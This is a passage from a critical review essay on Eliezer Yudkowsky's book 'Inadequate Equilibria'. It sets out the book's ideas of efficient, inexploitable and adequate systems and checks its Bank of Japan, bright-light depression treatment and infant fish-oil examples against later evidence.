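# Inadequate Equilibria: Eliezer Yudkowsky on when institutions fail and when an outsider can know better

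## What the book means by efficient, inexploitable and adequate

*Inadequate Equilibria* is a book of about 120 pages by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI. MIRI published it in November 2017 and put the whole text online for free. Yudkowsky addresses a single question, which is when you should think that you may be able to do something unusually well. His answer depends less on how clever you are than on how well other people are already doing it. The book isn't about AI, but MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* ranks it among the institute's most important nontechnical publications because it explains the background models that people there use to judge whether a project or strategy is promising.

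Yudkowsky contrasts two answers to the question of when an outsider can know better. According to the first, which he calls modesty, if you believe you have spotted something that doctors, central bankers or most people have missed, you are probably fooling yourself, since the people who disagree with you feel just as sure. His extreme example is the software developer Hal Finney, who proposed adopting the majority view on most issues and leaving it only for convincing reasons. Yudkowsky defends the second answer, inadequacy analysis, which involves asking who could already have acted on your idea, whether they would have gained by it, and whether anything stood in their way. In *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson fairly summarizes this as the view that you should expect to lose when many competitors want the same scarce thing,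 such as money or fame, but should take your disagreement seriously when bad incentives keep an institution's own experts from acting on what they know.

### Efficient prices

The analysis starts from finance and an old joke in which two economists pass a $20 bill on the street, and one says it can't be real because someone would have picked it up. That is silly on a quiet street, since five of the twenty young people Yudkowsky asked had found a $20 bill at some point. But the economist has a point if the bill has lain for several hours on the floor of Grand Central Station. Heavily traded shares are like the bill in Grand Central. Firms pay people with physics doctorates a great deal of money to find pricing errors, anyone who finds one can trade on it without asking permission, and the trade pushes the price towards the right level.

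A market is efficient, in Yudkowsky's wording, when you cannot predict the average change in its price. In symbols:

E[later price − present price | what you know] = 0

Suppose you think a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15 and a 50% chance of not moving. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15, which is zero. You can't expect to make money by buying or selling, even though there is a 50% chance of a large move and a rise is more likely than a fall.

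So big price swings are no evidence against efficiency. Yudkowsky recalls a magazine article that mocked a political prediction market (an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if some event happens) because its price moved whenever a new poll came out. The polls were new information, so the market would have been inefficient if its price had not moved.

The phrase "what you know" also makes efficiency relative to the observer. An executive who has seen next week's earnings report may well be able to predict the share price, so a market that is efficient for you can be inefficient for the executive. Yudkowsky compares your position to guessing how a superintelligent machine will err in estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. The estimate will be off by some amount, but the machine has already allowed for any reason you can think of to expect an error in one direction.

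The book's definition of efficiency omits a correction for risk that financial economists would add. Shares rise on average over the years, which compensates investors for the risk of losing money, so efficiency rules out only predictable gains beyond this compensation. The omission matters little for Yudkowsky's strongest claim, which covers only the prices of big companies' shares relative to one another over a few months.

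### Inexploitable markets

For a price to be efficient in both directions, people have to be able to bet that it will fall. In the stock market they do this by short-selling. They borrow a share, sell it, buy it back after the price has dropped, return it and keep the difference. The sale adds to supply and lowers the price. Where nobody can short, people who think a price is too high can only avoid buying.

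In a market that Yudkowsky calls inefficient but inexploitable, prices may be predictably wrong, but you can't find a strategy that knowably gets you much more money than the other participants get. The market for startup equity is an example. A photo-sharing company called Color Labs raised $41 million, $20 million of it from the well-known venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, while commenters on the forum Hacker News predicted that it would fail. It did, and the team sold itself to Apple for $7 million. The commenters had been right about the price, but they made nothing from it because nobody can short a startup's equity.

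Houses work the same way, which Yudkowsky illustrates with an invented town called Boomville. It has 100,000 houses, and 10,000 of them have come up for sale in the last year or so. About 20,000 buyers believe that prices can only go up. Another 10,000 people, all rational hedge fund managers, think that the shale-oil business may collapse and drag house prices down with it. The optimists bid against each other for the 10,000 houses until the price is so high that half the optimists give up. The sceptics have little effect on the price. They can decline to buy, which lowers demand a little, but they can't borrow a house, sell it to an optimist and return an identical one later. If they could, they would keep selling borrowed houses until the price came down.

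Underpricing doesn't last. If a seller asks much less than a house will predictably fetch next year, one investor with cash can correct the price by buying the house or bidding it up. A town with an overheated housing market can therefore have many overpriced houses but few underpriced ones. Careless buyers can easily lose money there, and even clever ones will find it hard to make a profit. An owner who thinks prices are too high can sell, but only the house they own.

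Yudkowsky uses "free energy" to mean a gain that somebody could take but nobody has yet taken. He pictures a horde of hungry organisms that eat it wherever it appears. An underpriced house is free energy, so a buyer soon takes it, but an overpriced house can stay overpriced because nobody can profit by correcting the price.

*Is the big rebound in housing rational* (2015), an article in the property magazine The Real Deal, traces the point about short-selling to a 1977 paper by Edward Miller, whom Yudkowsky also credits. It is less clear how much this point explains about real housing booms. In a survey of research on housing bubbles, the economists Glaeser and Nathanson list limits on short-selling among the possible causes, but they find more promise in theories of trend-chasing, where buyers see prices rise and expect them to keep rising. The two explanations are compatible, because the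 Boomville example starts with 20,000 optimists and trend-chasing would explain their optimism.

I'm less sure about the other half of the argument, that bargains vanish, because it needs investors who can recognise a bargain. *Housing bubbles*, a version of the same survey, describes a market where amateurs dominate, houses differ greatly from one another and information about their current value is limited. Some houses should stay underpriced in a market like that, at least for a while.

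At one point during the 2016 presidential election, for example, PredictIt, a prediction market open to Americans, gave Hillary Clinton a 60% chance of winning, while the larger international exchange Betfair gave her 80%. A winning contract pays $1, so a Clinton contract cost 60 cents on PredictIt and a Trump contract cost 20 cents on Betfair. Anyone who bought one of each would have paid 80 cents and collected $1 whichever of the two won, a return of 25%.

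Then come the rules. PredictIt took 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. A winning Clinton contract would have earned 40 cents, lost 4 of them to the first fee and about 5 cents more to the second, so the dollar would have arrived as 91 cents and the margin of 20 cents would have shrunk to 11. PredictIt also capped each bet at $850, American law restricted betting on overseas exchanges, and Yudkowsky would have owed 28% federal and 9.3% state income tax on any gains. He reckoned that buying Clinton contracts on PredictIt would bring him not much more than $30 in expected profit. (Clinton lost, so he would have lost the stake.)

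Yudkowsky argues that the rules that keep you from profiting from the price gap are also the reason it exists. Without them, other traders would have bought up the cheap contracts until the two prices were the same.

The 2024 election came close to testing this. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, compared average prices over the last month of the campaign. PredictIt, which still had its $850 cap, gave Donald Trump 53%, while four markets without such a cap gave him between 57% and 60%, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. Their data from PredictIt in 2016 suggest a reason for the gap. Registered Republicans there put 58% of their shares on Trump, and registered Democrats put 36%. Crane and Strumpf argue that the cap stops traders who only want a profit from betting enough to outweigh such loyalties. The 2016 comparison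 covers just 239 traders, so it is only weak evidence.

Prices on the uncapped exchanges weren't exactly the same, however. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) compared two of them, Polymarket and Kalshi, neither of which charged trading fees on the presidential race. Before election night their prices differed by about 3 cents on average and at times by as much as 7. The contracts weren't quite the same bet, since Polymarket paid out when the news networks called the race and Kalshi paid out on the inauguration. A trader who bought on both sides to profit from the gap might have had to leave the money there until January. The two exchanges also had partly different customers.

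A further result is harder to reconcile with the idea that no free energy goes unclaimed. Gebele and Matthes simulated a simple strategy that always took the best available price mismatch between two platforms and held it until the event was settled. After fees and other trading costs, it returned about 1,219% over 800 days, from 15 trades. They assumed that the trader could legally hold contracts on every platform. These markets look exploitable for anyone with that access, but many real people didn't have it, and its absence was one of the things that stopped Yudkowsky in 2016.

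### Adequate systems

Outside finance, this style of argument soon leads to absurd conclusions. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) gives the example that if American health care cost more than it needed to, some entrepreneur would have become rich by opening a cheaper hospital. Nobody has, so health care must be reasonably priced. Similar arguments would show that modern science and American public transport have no serious faults. But competition removes only the opportunities that competitors want and are able to take, and there may not be many people competing to provide cheap health care.

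For this, Yudkowsky introduces adequacy. A system is adequate at a given rate of exchange if people in it have already taken the obvious opportunities to turn one thing into another at that rate or better. For example, part of the medical system might be adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000. If a known way to do that goes unused, the system is inadequate at that rate, though it might still be adequate at a rate that saves more lives per dollar.

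Inexploitability is measured in one unit, such as dollars. A system is inexploitable if no strategy you could think up and carry out would knowably get you much more of that resource than other people get. Inadequacy is measured in a ratio of two units, such as lives per dollar or treatments per hour of research. A system is inadequate if the people in it could convert one into the other at that rate but are doing something else. A system can easily be inexploitable in dollars and inadequate in lives per dollar. Yudkowsky reads his two main cases, the Bank of Japan's monetary policy and a home-made light treatment for winter depression, this way. He thought he could do better than the professionals in both cases, but he didn't expect to get rich from it.

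Yudkowsky uses a toy model of research to show how a field full of hard-working people can end up inadequate. In the model, a project needs one academic, who wants citations, and one funder. He supposes that somebody in the field is virtually certain to take any visible project that brings in at least two citations per day of work, such as 80 citations for 40 days. The usual return is far lower, perhaps ten citations for a year's work.

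Suppose first that the funders are entirely altruistic and will pay for anything that yields one quality-adjusted life-year (QALY) per $100. A QALY is a year of life in full health, or its equivalent in longer but less healthy life. A project worth 1,000 QALYs per dollar could still go undone if it brought no citations, but one researcher who cares more about lives than citations would be enough to change that. That researcher would pick the project up and find a willing funder, and the field would then be adequate at 1,000 QALYs per dollar. A second such researcher would take on the next project, worth perhaps 500 QALYs per dollar, and so on.

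Yudkowsky then supposes that the funders want prestige, which he measures in microHawkings, each a millionth of the glory of an association with Stephen Hawking. Some funder will always pay a dollar for 20 of them, or $50,000 for a whole Hawking. Projects that offer both two citations a day and 20 microHawkings per dollar get done, but a project that would save 100 QALYs per dollar and offers neither does not. An altruistic researcher who wants to work on it can't find a funder, and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher. One altruist in the right place could repair the first version of the field, but here each would need the other. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no one gains by changing course alone.

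Yudkowsky admits that the model has gaps. Academia matches researchers with funders far less efficiently than a stock exchange matches buyers with sellers, so some projects that would satisfy both sides still won't get done. Two altruists who happened to find each other could also break the deadlock. A bigger problem is that Yudkowsky assumes the prestige motive, which he takes from the economist Robin Hanson, for the sake of the example, and then a few pages later writes about real universities as if he had established it.

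Although the second version of the field leaves so much good undone, it contains no free energy. The people inside compete for publications, grants and reputation, and a newcomer would have to beat them at that. Yudkowsky thinks newcomers often miss this. They see a system doing its official job badly and conclude that someone who could do the job better could take over. But the researchers have no spare hours, the journals have no spare pages, and other people are already competing for every dollar that Bill Gates gives away. For a short period after the Second World War, money flowed into American science faster than universities could produce new graduate students, and scientists could pursue ideas they liked, but Yudkowsky says that slack is long gone.

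### Civilizational inadequacy

Yudkowsky then moves from single systems to society as a whole. His thesis of civilizational inadequacy, which he states only "roughly" and through one example, is that large, visible and fixable failures by leading institutions should not surprise us. In his example, a rich democracy's central bank keeps making a mistake even though respected economists have explained it in print, the government has pressed the bank to stop, and trillions of dollars are at stake.

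This thesis is much looser than his definition of adequacy. A claim about adequacy specifies a rate, so in principle you can check it by looking for an unused opportunity that beats the rate, but the thesis doesn't specify one. Yudkowsky doesn't say how often leading institutions fail, how big a failure has to be to count, or what he is comparing them with, and any society looks inadequate compared with an imaginary one whose people are cleverer. The thesis is a reason not to dismiss a report of failure merely because the institution is prestigious, but you would still need separate evidence that the report is true.

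Yudkowsky recognizes that the idea of inadequacy is easy to abuse. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, the book's fourth chapter, he describes a sloppy reasoner who decides that physicists can't be trusted about the Higgs boson because they belong to a broken academic system. He warns that someone who finds inadequacy everywhere might as well be blind. He also thinks people usually discover that a system is broken by reading about the damage, as in economists' accounts of American health care, rather than by reasoning from incentives.

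## Two tests of an outsider's judgment: the Bank of Japan and light for winter depression

In a footnote to an earlier report, Yudkowsky declined to use Japan's growth rate to represent a fully developed economy because he thought the Bank of Japan's monetary policy was "utterly deranged". A friend he calls John asked how he could know that, since Japan also had a shrinking and ageing population, few women in paid work and heavy regulation, any of which might explain a slump. Yudkowsky replied that he had read economists' blogs, including Scott Sumner's, had seen some of the bloggers' earlier predictions come true, and had decided to trust those who thought the Bank was creating too little money.

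### Too little money

Yudkowsky says very little in the book about how creating money could produce real goods. In a footnote, he suggests looking up "sticky wages", the idea that employers rarely cut pay in yen or dollars even when prices are falling. Suppose a factory sells its output for ¥100 million a year, spends ¥25 million on materials and pays ¥70 million in wages, leaving a profit of ¥5 million. Then money becomes scarce, people spend less, and prices fall by a tenth. The factory now takes in ¥90 million and pays ¥22.5 million for materials, but its wage bill is still ¥70 million. It loses ¥2.5 million and lays people off, although the workers are as skilled as before and the machines run as well. If the central bank creates enough money to bring spending back up, the factory can rehire them and the country gets the goods they make. Wages eventually adjust, so the losses from any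 one spell of tight money fade.

Yudkowsky then asks why such a costly mistake would last. Only the Bank controls the supply of yen, and its governors earn no bonus when the economy grows. A fund manager who sees the mistake can't profit by betting against Japanese shares, because other investors have seen it too and the shares are already cheap. Even a successful bet wouldn't make the Bank print money. The government pressed for a change, but the Bank refused. The error could therefore persist for years without anyone passing up an easy gain.

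Yudkowsky accepts that none of this shows the Bank was wrong. He writes that a competent Bank would not have been surprising either. The point about bonuses also seems weak, because a governor who ended a twenty-year slump would be famous, and central bankers presumably care about that.

### What happened after 2013

Less than a month after the exchange with John, Yudkowsky seemed to get his answer. Shinzo Abe had recently become prime minister after campaigning on monetary policy. Under a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, the Bank of Japan set out to double the money supply by buying bonds with newly created money. Yudkowsky reports that real GDP (inflation-adjusted output) immediately grew by 2.3%, after previously trending downward. He concludes that a lack of money had kept Japan's economy that far below capacity.

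The official figures don't fit this story. In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Matthew Barnett (2023) found that real GDP had not been falling before 2013, except during the global financial crisis. It grew about 2.0% in 2013, but Barnett saw no clear change in the trend after Kuroda took over. The Bank was aiming for 2% inflation, but Japan had no substantial, sustained inflation until 2022. Prices did jump in April 2014, almost certainly because the sales tax rose.

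Yudkowsky also cites a 2017 article as an update on the policy's success. Barnett points out that the article gives no figures for real GDP. It deals mainly with unemployment, and its only data series shows the share of prime-age adults in the labour force, where the effect looks weak to him. Barnett objects to Yudkowsky presenting the episode as a confirmed prediction. He doesn't think the Bank was wrong to print more money, and he doesn't strongly disagree with Sumner's general views.

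Sumner replied to Barnett that he still thought the new policy had raised real GDP, but that "trillions of dollars" seemed excessive, since money doesn't affect output in the long run. He pointed out that unemployment fell well below its level in the small boom of 2006, and that growth held up better after the 2014 tax rise than after a similar one in the 1990s. The working-age population was also growing much more slowly than before, so even an unchanged growth rate could reflect an improvement. He thought Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong.

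Sumner and Yudkowsky both mention that Japanese shares rose on news of the easing. The rise is decent evidence that investors expected companies to earn more yen, but weaker evidence about real output, because higher prices and a cheaper currency can raise profits in yen without companies producing more.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argue that, since inflation stayed so low, the Bank never really carried out the policy he wanted and his prediction went untested. Barnett answers that if tight money had been costing trillions, even a partial fix should have brought a noticeable recovery, but real GDP grew only about 1% a year from 2013 to 2017. This is evidence against a very large effect, but a gain of one or two percent of GDP, spread over several years, would be hard to see on a chart.

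The Bank's own estimate is about that size. In December 2024 it published a review of 25 years of its unconventional policies, such as large-scale bond buying. According to investingLive's *Bank of Japan comprehensive review on past monetary easing steps* (2024), the Bank estimated that large-scale easing had raised GDP by 1.3% to 1.8% and had lowered long-term interest rates by about one percentage point since 2016. It also conceded that the easing had not been effective enough to anchor inflation at 2%. *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy* (Kihara and Yamazaki, 2024) reports that the Bank also listed side effects, including distortion of the government bond market.

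The Bank was reviewing its own policy, and outside economists thought it had been too lenient. Arab News' *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024) reported their complaint that the Bank had not properly analysed the side effects. By September 2024 the Bank held ¥569 trillion of government bonds, more than half of the total.

Its estimate still gives some idea of how long the gains would take to reach "trillions." Japan produced about $5 trillion in 2013. If the easing raised each year's output by 1.3% to 1.8%, it added $65 billion to $90 billion a year and would have needed more than twenty years to add $2 trillion. A policy that reached the inflation target might have done more.

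A rough calculation supports a larger figure. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's first chapter noted that GDP per working-age adult grew 1.4% a year in Japan between 1992 and 2007, against 2.0% in the United States. The reader cited the small gap in the Bank's defence, but over fifteen years, in a $5 trillion economy, 0.6 points a year compounds to more than $3 trillion of lost output. This estimate is only valid if tight money caused most of the gap, rather than other factors such as slow productivity growth, which the economists Hayashi and Prescott emphasised. Japan also has to have been capable of matching the American rate, even though American growth in that period ended in a financial bubble.

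In October 2026 the Bank judged that underlying inflation had "generally" reached 2%, nearly 14 years after adopting a target it had hoped to hit in two, according to Xinhua's *Japan's central bank keeps interest rate unchanged, says inflation target generally achieved* (2026). The Bank had raised its interest rate to 1.25% in September, the highest in 31 years. It expects prices excluding fresh food to rise 2.5% in fiscal 2026, according to EconoTimes' *BOJ Holds Rate Around 1.25%* (2026), and it now worries that inflation will overshoot. This doesn't change the result of the 2013 test, because Xinhua attributes the recent inflation largely to outside causes such as energy prices. A weak yen has also contributed, though, and years of low Japanese interest rates probably helped to weaken it.

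Money was probably too tight in Japan before 2013. Sumner thinks so, Barnett doesn't dispute it, and a central bank that fell short of its inflation target for years after a huge easing can hardly have been too loose beforehand. How much this cost Japan is far less certain, and the 2013 easing didn't settle the question. Yudkowsky seems to have picked a good blogger to trust, but then misjudged the size of the Bank of Japan's error and whether events had proved him right. He could have checked the growth trend against published figures in an afternoon.

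Yudkowsky was also less of a lone outsider than the story suggests. While writing the chapter, he discovered that Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank too. He had chosen between two groups of experts, which is useful but easier than seeing something they had all missed.

### One hundred and thirty light bulbs

Yudkowsky could test the second case himself. His wife, Brienne, has severe seasonal affective disorder (SAD), a depression that returns each winter. By 2014 she had tried sitting in front of a small lightbox for an hour a day without success, but spending part of the winter in the Chilean sun had worked. Yudkowsky concluded that she needed more light than a lightbox provides. He strung up 65 LED bulbs in the living room and 65 in her bedroom, each equivalent to a 60-watt bulb, for about $600.

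Her symptoms mostly went away in the winter of 2015. The following winter she had fewer bulbs around her most of the time and was only partly cured, but she still suffered much less than in earlier years and had no suicidal thoughts. Yudkowsky would be "moderately surprised" if the treatment worked reliably for other people, because most things don't work reliably for depression, but he thinks it would work often enough to be worth trying in severe cases that resist other treatment.

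Lumens measure how much light a lamp gives out, and lux measure how much of it reaches a surface such as your eye. The standard treatment is 30 minutes in front of a lightbox at 10,000 lux, which comes to 5,000 lux-hours. The apartment reached only about 2,000 lux, but it allowed longer exposure, and ten hours at that level comes to 20,000 lux-hours.

Older trials suggest that longer sessions can make up for dimmer light, at least to a point. Terman (2005) reports that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes at 10,000 lux brought remission in about 75% of patients, which matched the best results from two hours at 2,500 lux. Two hours at 2,500 lux and 30 minutes at 10,000 lux both come to 5,000 lux-hours.

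The timing of Brienne's light may have helped her as much as the number of bulbs. A timer turned on her bedroom lights at 7:30 in the morning, before she woke. In the pooled trials that Terman describes, a week of morning treatment brought remission in 53% of patients, against 38% for evening treatment and 32% for midday.

Her lightbox may also have been too dim. David Chapman, a writer who builds bright lamps for his own winter depression, argues in *MORE LUX* that most boxes sold as 10,000 lux deliver about 2,000 at the distance where people sit. If hers was one of those, a brighter box might have been enough.

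### Had anyone tried it before?

Yudkowsky searched online for anyone who had tried treating resistant SAD with a great many lights, and found nothing. Later he bought a used collection of papers for $6 and found no experiments with all-day light as bright as his apartment's. He would have bet only at close to even odds that nobody had published one, but he thought it entirely plausible that researchers had never tried something so obvious.

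Swedish psychiatrists had been using brightly lit rooms for decades. Rastad, Wetterberg and Martin (2017), in *Patients' Experience of Winter Depression and Light Room Treatment*, trace the rooms to the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, where Wetterberg and colleagues designed the first one in the 1970s to study how light affects hormones. Researchers adapted them for treatment in the 1980s and 1990s. At the clinic in the 2017 study, patients sat for two hours on weekday mornings in a white room lit to 1,500 lux, with white sheets over the furniture.

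*Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rastad, Ulfberg and Lindberg, 2011) reports a survey in which 39 of the 99 Swedish psychiatric departments that responded offered light rooms, at intensities of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 lux. Researchers had published trials of light rooms in Finland in 1993 and in Sweden in 1995.

A larger Swedish trial followed, *Light room therapy effective in mild forms of seasonal affective disorder* (2008). It randomly assigned 50 adults with SAD or a milder form of it to a light room or to a three-week waiting list. Symptoms fell by at least half in 13 of 24 people in the treatment group and in none of the 24 on the waiting list. But people on a waiting list know they aren't being treated, so expecting to improve could explain some of the difference.

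Whole-room light had therefore already been tested by 2014, and at up to 6,000 lux some of the rooms were brighter than Yudkowsky's apartment. But two hours at 1,500 lux is only 3,000 lux-hours, far less than someone gets from living under the lights all day. The Swedish trial also excluded anyone who had already had light therapy, as Rastad and colleagues explain, so it didn't test whether a bright room helps people a lightbox hasn't helped, and that narrower idea may well have been untested.

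Yudkowsky attributes the gap to researchers having little incentive to be creative. Chapman offers a simpler explanation, that most research used 10,000 lux because that was the brightest level practical with fluorescent bulbs, and cheap, powerful LEDs came later. Chapman was writing about much brighter home lighting by 2015, according to *hello ufo and farewell historical artifact*. When two people have the same idea at about the same time, a change in technology is a likely reason. Sweden's light rooms give Yudkowsky's explanation some support, though. Rastad and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that Sweden hadn't approved light therapy as an evidence-based treatment, and that patients knew clinics had been closing the rooms.

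### A randomized trial at home

The book led to a proper test. Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022), in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, randomly assigned patients to one of two four-week treatments. One group spent at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home, and the other spent 30 minutes a day in front of a standard 10,000-lux lightbox. Patients rated their own symptoms on a 29-item questionnaire at the start, after two weeks and after four. All 62 who began treatment were still available at the end, and there were no significant adverse effects.

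Both groups improved considerably and by similar amounts. Within the bright-room group, people with more lux tended to improve more, but this analysis was exploratory. A reader of *Paper is published*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, counted only six data points at or above the 2,000 lux of Yudkowsky's apartment. The new treatment did about as well as the old one, which is hard to reconcile with another reader's view that the study had proved the book's "overall point".

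The trial was a small proof of concept. *Home-based light room therapy for seasonal affective disorder*, a Universität Witten/Herdecke registration that appears to be for the same trial, lists a target of 176 patients. With only 62, the trial could easily have missed a moderate difference between the treatments. Both groups received an active treatment, so the trial can't separate the effect of light from the effect of expecting to get better.

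The bigger problem for Yudkowsky's claim is that he had predicted bright rooms would help some people for whom lightboxes didn't work, but Sandkühler and colleagues compared the two treatments in SAD patients generally. Two treatments can have the same average effect and still help different people, so his prediction remains open.

In *Preprint is out! 100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (2021), the researchers thanked Yudkowsky for inspiring the study and helping them find funding. He had written that he wasn't trying to interest SAD researchers in his results, because when something like this doesn't get done, the reason is usually deeper than nobody having thought of it. In this case, a few interested people and some money were enough to get a first trial done.

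Others have begun to follow it up. In *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder* (2025), Giordano, Longo and colleagues plan to compare a lightbox with at least six hours a day in a room lit by parallel beams, which look more like sunlight. They predict that the room will work better, but the paper contains no results.

Buying the bulbs was still sensible, whether or not Swedish doctors had tried the idea first. At $600, they cost less than four months in Chile, the risk was low, and the couple would know within a winter whether the bulbs helped.

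### Why it wouldn't make him rich

Yudkowsky considers the objection that a working treatment would be worth a fortune. If 7% of Americans have severe SAD and lightboxes help about half of them, some 9 million people would still need a treatment, and many of them could afford to pay about $1,000 each. The 7% looks high, since Rastad and colleagues put the prevalence of SAD at between 1% and 2.4% of the general population. On their figures, the market would be about 1.5 to 3.6 million people, which is still large.

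He nevertheless did not expect to get rich, because many people compete to make money, while few build their careers around inventing alternatives to the lightbox. But companies do sell lightboxes, and one with a clearly better product should be able to take customers from the others.

Chapman's account of the market suggests why that might be difficult. A lux figure is meaningless without the distance from the lamp, which nearly all sellers leave out, so buyers can't easily tell a strong lamp from a weak one. Buyers who understand the difference don't need a specialist company. Chapman built a 90,000-lumen set-up for about $215 from light bars meant for off-road vehicles, and by 2021 he was recommending a $200 stadium light available on Amazon.

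## Why institutions fail: infant feeding and the three kinds of cause

Yudkowsky's main example of a failing institution is American medicine, particularly how its hospitals fed babies who couldn't digest food. These babies get their nutrients through a vein, sometimes for months. From 1961 the fat in the American mixture came from soybean oil, and many of the babies developed liver disease. European doctors could use Omegaven, an emulsion made from fish oil, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not approved it. According to Yudkowsky, American doctors in 2016 needed special permission to use it, and could apply only after the baby's liver was already damaged.

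### What fish oil did

Yudkowsky takes his figures from a popular diet book. Of 49 babies on soybean oil, 12 died and 6 needed a liver transplant, 37% in total. Of 42 babies who switched to fish oil after developing liver damage, 3 died and 1 needed a transplant, just under 10% in total.

A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the comparison wasn't randomized. Mark Puder and colleagues at Boston Children's Hospital, who published it in 2009, gave fish oil to all 42 babies in their trial and compared them with 49 others who had developed the disease on soybean oil. The two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, a baby had to live long enough to join the fish-oil group, which would make the treatment look more effective than it was.

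The amount of fat may matter as well as the kind. *Omega-3 Fatty Acids in Modern Parenteral Nutrition*, a 2016 review, links the disease to long-term doses above one gram per kilogram of body weight a day. In *Modifying Serum Plant Sterol Concentrations* (2019), nine children on fish oil got about one gram per kilogram a day, while three of the five infants in a soybean-oil group were getting about three grams after three weeks. If the Boston groups differed in the same way, some of the benefit may have come from giving less fat.

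Yudkowsky's explanation is that soybean oil has too much omega-6 fat, which hinders the body from making an omega-3 fat it needs. But soybean oil also contains plant sterols, which are another possible cause. The 2019 study measured about 300 micrograms of one sterol per millilitre of the soybean emulsion and detected none in Omegaven. The FDA label states that nobody has shown that the balance of omega-6 and omega-3 causes the good outcomes.

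About a thousand American babies a year are born with short bowel syndrome, and two-thirds of them develop the liver disease, according to a footnote in the book. If changing the oil really cut deaths and transplants from 37% to 10%, it would have spared about 180 of these babies a year. *The Use of Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion*, a 2012 review, reports that 15% of patients whose bile flow is impaired develop end-stage liver disease, which would be about 100 babies a year. Babies with other conditions get the disease too, so the total could be higher, but Aaronson's "thousands of babies" dying or suffering brain damage every year looks like an exaggeration.

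### Fourteen years to approval

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote Slate Star Codex, later traced how Omegaven reached American hospitals. His Astral Codex Ten post, *Details Of The Infant Fish Oil Story*, relies mainly on an award speech by Kathleen Gura, a pharmacist at Boston Children's. In 2002 Gura needed a fat for a child with a soy allergy. A nutritionist who went to European conferences mentioned Omegaven, and the FDA allowed the import within 48 hours. Gura gave the leftovers to Puder, who was studying liver disease in laboratory animals, and the animals given it didn't get the disease. In 2004 they tried it on a baby named Charlie, who had run out of other options, and he recovered.

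Convincing anyone else was much harder. The team wrote almost 20 grant proposals and was always told that everyone knew the fats weren't to blame. Fresenius, which made Omegaven, saw little profit in getting American approval for a cheap product that treated a rare disease. After what Gura called a "media war", the company applied in 2012. The FDA approved Omegaven on July 27, 2018, eight months after Yudkowsky's book came out, and Fresenius Kabi (2018) announced in December that it was on sale. The approval covers children whose bile flow is already impaired. According to the label, Omegaven is not for prevention.

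In Jabberwocking's *A 3-part story about short bowel syndrome and the FDA*, the journalist Kevin Drum objected to using this history against the FDA, which Gura had praised. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Drum on the Fish Oil Story* that the agency's staff had behaved well, but he blamed the law, which bans every treatment until somebody pays for years of studies and paperwork. A reader of Aaronson's review thought the biggest problem was the company's decision not to seek approval. These explanations are compatible, since the company held back because applying was so expensive. But one good drug that arrived late can't show that the barrier is too high, because you would also have to count the bad drugs it keeps out.

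Yudkowsky gets some of the history wrong. He writes that in 2012 Boston Children's was the only American hospital able to provide the fish-oil mixture, but Texas Medical Center's *New Drug Helps Reverse Liver Damage in Preemies* (2018) reports that Texas Children's Hospital had treated nearly 300 babies with Omegaven over the previous decade. He also infers from the continuing deaths that "literally nobody on Earth" understood the problem, could lead a project and considered this the most important thing to do with their life. Gura and Puder had been working on it for more than a decade by then, and the company had already applied to the FDA.

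There is still no large trial. Alexander cites a Cochrane review, a systematic survey of the medical evidence, that found only one weak study on whether fish oil reverses the disease. But UpToDate, a reference work for doctors, suggests fish oil for babies whose liver disease is getting worse. *Exclusive Fish Oil Lipid Emulsion Rescue Strategy Improves Cholestasis in Neonates*, a 2023 pilot study, found that bile flow improved in newborns who switched from a partly fish-oil emulsion to pure fish oil. The treatment probably helps, but it is uncertain how much and why.

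### Decisions that don't benefit the person making them

Yudkowsky explains the failure through a dialogue in which a visitor from a better-run planet keeps asking why people don't just stop harming the babies. Simplicio, a student, blames wicked and stupid people, while Cecie, a cynical economist, blames the system. Cecie groups the causes into three kinds: decision-makers who are not beneficiaries, asymmetric information, and inferior equilibria.

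A large trial of fish oil would have benefited babies, but the researchers who ran it and the funders who paid for it would have gained little. Scientists give most of the credit to whoever makes a discovery and very little to those who confirm it. The book's model of research funding is similar, in that nobody takes on projects that bring no citations or prestige. On the visitor's planet, by contrast, two independent "replicators" check every important finding and share the honours with the person who suggested it.

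The grant refusals and the company's reluctance fit this explanation, but another obstacle had nothing to do with rewards. The Boston doctors were so sure fish oil worked that they thought it unethical to leave babies on soybean oil for a larger trial. Alexander reports that a randomized trial in Hong Kong broke down for a similar reason, when parents found out what was going on and demanded the fish oil.

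An example Yudkowsky used in earlier years supports him better. Infections from central lines, tubes into large veins, were killing 60,000 American patients a year. A five-item checklist that included hand-washing could cut the infections by half or more, but hospitals were slow to adopt it. Yudkowsky found that infections had fallen 43% by 2015. The researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform, had tied hospitals' federal payments to reducing these infections. If that was why they fell, hospitals changed once infections started to cost them money.

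### Pleas that nobody can check

Asymmetric information means that one party knows something another needs to know but can't credibly convey it. The standard example is a used car. Suppose a good car is worth $10,000, a faulty one (a "lemon") is worth $5,000, and buyers think that 40% of the cars for sale are lemons. They will pay 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 5,000, or $8,000. An honest owner can't convince buyers by promising that a car is sound, because a dishonest owner would make the same promise. Some owners of good cars refuse to sell for $8,000, so the share of lemons rises and the price falls further.

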